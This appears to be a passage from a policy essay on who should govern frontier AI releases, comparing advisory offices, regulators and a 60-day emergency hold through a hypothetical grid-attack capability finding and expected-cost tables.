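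### The case for keeping experts as advisers

A hospital that expects a new model to speed up research may accept a risk that a power company would refuse. Experts with binding power would have to decide whose position prevails, and no test result could settle that.

The power to stop releases would also be very valuable to whoever controlled it, because delaying one company's model by three months might decide which company led the industry. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably threaten to dismiss the regulator's leaders unless they delayed a critic's product or approved a friend's. An adviser is less tempting to control because nobody has to follow the advice.

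Experts on AI often disagree, and a binding vote can hide how much. If the EU panel's alerts were binding, 31 members could stop a model over the objections of the other 29. An advisory panel can publish both opinions and let elected politicians see how closely the members were divided.

Finally, voters cannot remove an expert who wrongly blocks a useful model. They may not know what they missed, like patients who never received a delayed drug. The legislature can change the regulator's powers, but it has to recognise the mistake first.

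### Five decisions

These arguments are stronger for some decisions than for others. Disagreement about values is a strong reason not to let experts decide how much risk is acceptable, but a weak reason to let politicians decide what a test found.

| Decision | Who should make it | What the experts should do |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk to accept | Elected legislators | Explain what each possible threshold would mean |
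| What a model can do | Experts | Test it and publish the uncertainty |
| How to test models | Experts, within limits set by legislators | Write the methods and keep them current |
| Whether to halt a release in an emergency | Experts for a short time, then elected politicians | Order the halt and give reasons |
| Whether to approve a state-run AI project | Elected legislators | Advise from outside the project |

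Legislators should vote on the risk threshold because it determines who bears the danger and who benefits. They will be reluctant, since a member who votes for a threshold of 0.1% has publicly accepted a small chance of disaster. The American draft lets them avoid this by leaving the figure to companies, auditors and the Secretary of Commerce. Congress could instead ask an advisory office for three possible thresholds, with the likely cost and harm of each, and require itself to vote on them. Most members would still need help to understand the figures, but they would not need to know how to test a model.

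Experts should determine whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, and politicians should not put that question to a vote. Politicians can question the testers and pay a second team to repeat the work, but only better evidence should change the finding. A minister who wants to release the model anyway can say that the benefits justify the risk, and voters can then judge that decision. If the minister could rewrite the finding, voters would not know that the minister had accepted a risk.

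Experts who test frontier models need to be free to change their methods quickly, because a test can become useless within months. But a stricter test also delays more harmless models, so legislators should decide what share of dangerous models they are willing to miss and what share of harmless ones they are willing to delay. If no test can meet both limits, the experts should say so and ask legislators to relax one. The American draft would sensibly revoke an auditor's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. However, it would let each auditor propose its own methods, so companies could look for the most lenient auditor the center had approved. The draft also calls for common minimum standards, which would make this harder.

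Experts should be able to order an emergency halt before legislators act, because a mistaken delay usually does less lasting harm than a disaster. But they should not be able to keep a model off the market indefinitely based on an early finding.

If the president asked Congress for money to build a frontier model in a government laboratory, many of the best-qualified experts would hope to work there. Congress would then face Senator Bartlett's problem of taking advice from the people who would spend the money. A regulator under the president would also have to police the president's own project. The American draft would offer little protection, since its definition of catastrophic risk excludes danger from "lawful activity of the Federal Government".

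Congress can refuse to pay for such a project, which makes independent advice to Congress especially useful. Advisers with security clearances could examine the secret details, but the decision to build the model should be public, because taxpayers would bear the risk as well as the cost.

### Thirty days before release

The emergency halt is the hardest of these decisions to design. In a hypothetical case, a company plans to release a model in 30 days. Outside evaluators then find that the model can break into an electricity network's control systems in the laboratory without human help, but they are not sure it could do so elsewhere.

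The table shows what would happen in this case under three designs. In the first, a congressional office can only report. In the second, a regulator can forbid the release for as long as it thinks necessary. In the third, the regulator can impose a 60-day hold, which lapses unless elected politicians extend it.

| Day | Advisory report | Regulator's order | 60-day hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Evaluators tell the advisory office | Evaluators tell the regulator | Evaluators tell the regulator |
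| 10 | Analysts interview both sides | The regulator forbids the release | The regulator forbids the release until day 70 |
| 14 | Committee leaders receive the report | The company starts work on a fix | A second team starts repeating the tests |
| 30 | The company releases the model | The model stays off the market | The model stays off the market |
| 45 | A committee holds a hearing | The regulator asks for more tests | The second team reports to Congress |
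| 60 | Members start drafting a bill | The company submits its fix | Congress votes on an extension |
| 70 | The bill is still in committee | The regulator reviews the fix | The company may release the model unless the hold has been extended |
| 150 | The bill may reach a vote | The regulator allows the release | Any extension ends |

The advisory office meets the two-week deadline in H.R. 10946, which leaves Congress 16 days to act. Congress can pass a law that fast, but rarely does. The report could still matter, because a company that ignored a written warning would struggle to defend itself in court after an attack. The company might also postpone the release voluntarily.

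The EU's procedure could stop the model before its release on day 30, but with little time to spare. If the scientific panel sent an alert on day 7, the AI Office would have until day 21 to decide what to do. But if the panel first asked for company documents on day 2, the AI Office could take until day 16 to approve the request, and the company might need another week to answer. If the panel then voted on day 25, the office would have until day 39 to decide, nine days after the release. The Commission can act without waiting for the panel, so it could avoid this delay if its own staff recognised the danger.

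### What would a false alarm cost?

The evaluators may be wrong. Suppose each day of delay after day 30 costs the company and its customers $10 million. A false alarm then costs them nothing under the advisory design if the company ignores the report. It costs them $400 million under the hold, which delays the release by 40 days, and $1.2 billion under the regulator's order, which delays it by 120 days.

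Now suppose the finding is correct, and that releasing the unrepaired model would cause $20 billion in damage. Under the advisory design, the company releases it and the damage follows. The regulator prevents the damage at a cost of $1.2 billion in delay. The result of the hold depends on politicians. If they extend a justified hold three times out of four, its average cost is

0.75 × $1.2 billion + 0.25 × ($0.4 billion + $20 billion) = $6 billion.

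The next table combines the two cases, assuming that politicians never extend a hold after a false alarm.

| Chance that the finding is correct | Advisory report | 60-day hold | Regulator's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **$200 million** | $456 million | $1,200 million |
| 10% | $2,000 million | **$960 million** | $1,200 million |
| 30% | $6,000 million | $2,080 million | **$1,200 million** |

With these numbers, the hold has the lowest expected loss when the chance is between about 3% and 14%. If politicians extended justified holds 19 times out of 20, the upper limit would rise to about 45%. The case for the hold therefore depends heavily on whether politicians can decide within 60 days.

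The financial case for a hold also depends on the regulator being slow to clear false alarms. If the regulator cleared them by day 70 instead of day 150, its order would cost less than the hold at every probability. A legislature that trusted its regulator to do this would have no financial reason to prefer a hold. It might still want one, because even a prompt regulator would be deciding how much danger other people should accept.

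### Who answers for the result?

If the office only advises, the company is responsible for releasing the model. Legislators who received the office's report cannot easily claim that nobody warned them, at least if the office publishes its main findings. If a regulator orders a delay, its leaders answer for that delay, and politicians can criticise them whatever happens.

The hold divides responsibility more clearly, since experts answer for the first 60 days and politicians for what follows. But if Congress never votes on an extension, the model goes on sale without any member having approved it, so the company's lobbyists would only need to keep the extension off the agenda.

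Congress could prevent this by guaranteeing itself a vote. The law could force the extension out of committee after a fixed number of days, limit debate, and require a final vote by day 60. Members would then have to record whether they wanted to release the model. Congress could also reverse the default, so that a hold continued until politicians lifted it. That would be safer if the experts were right, but if politicians did nothing, a temporary order would in effect become a permanent ban.

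American law adds another difficulty. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a law, which the president can veto, so neither a committee nor a single chamber could extend the hold by itself. Congress could let the president extend it alone, which would be faster, but a president could then pressure the company by threatening a longer hold.

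A hold with a guaranteed vote seems the best of the three designs when the evidence is new and a release would be hard to reverse. The law should prevent the regulator from imposing a second hold on the same evidence, or 60 days could become a year. It should also let the regulator end a hold early if the second team finds the first was wrong. It would also have to account for the congressional calendar, since a hold that began in late July could lose more than half its 60 days to the summer recess.
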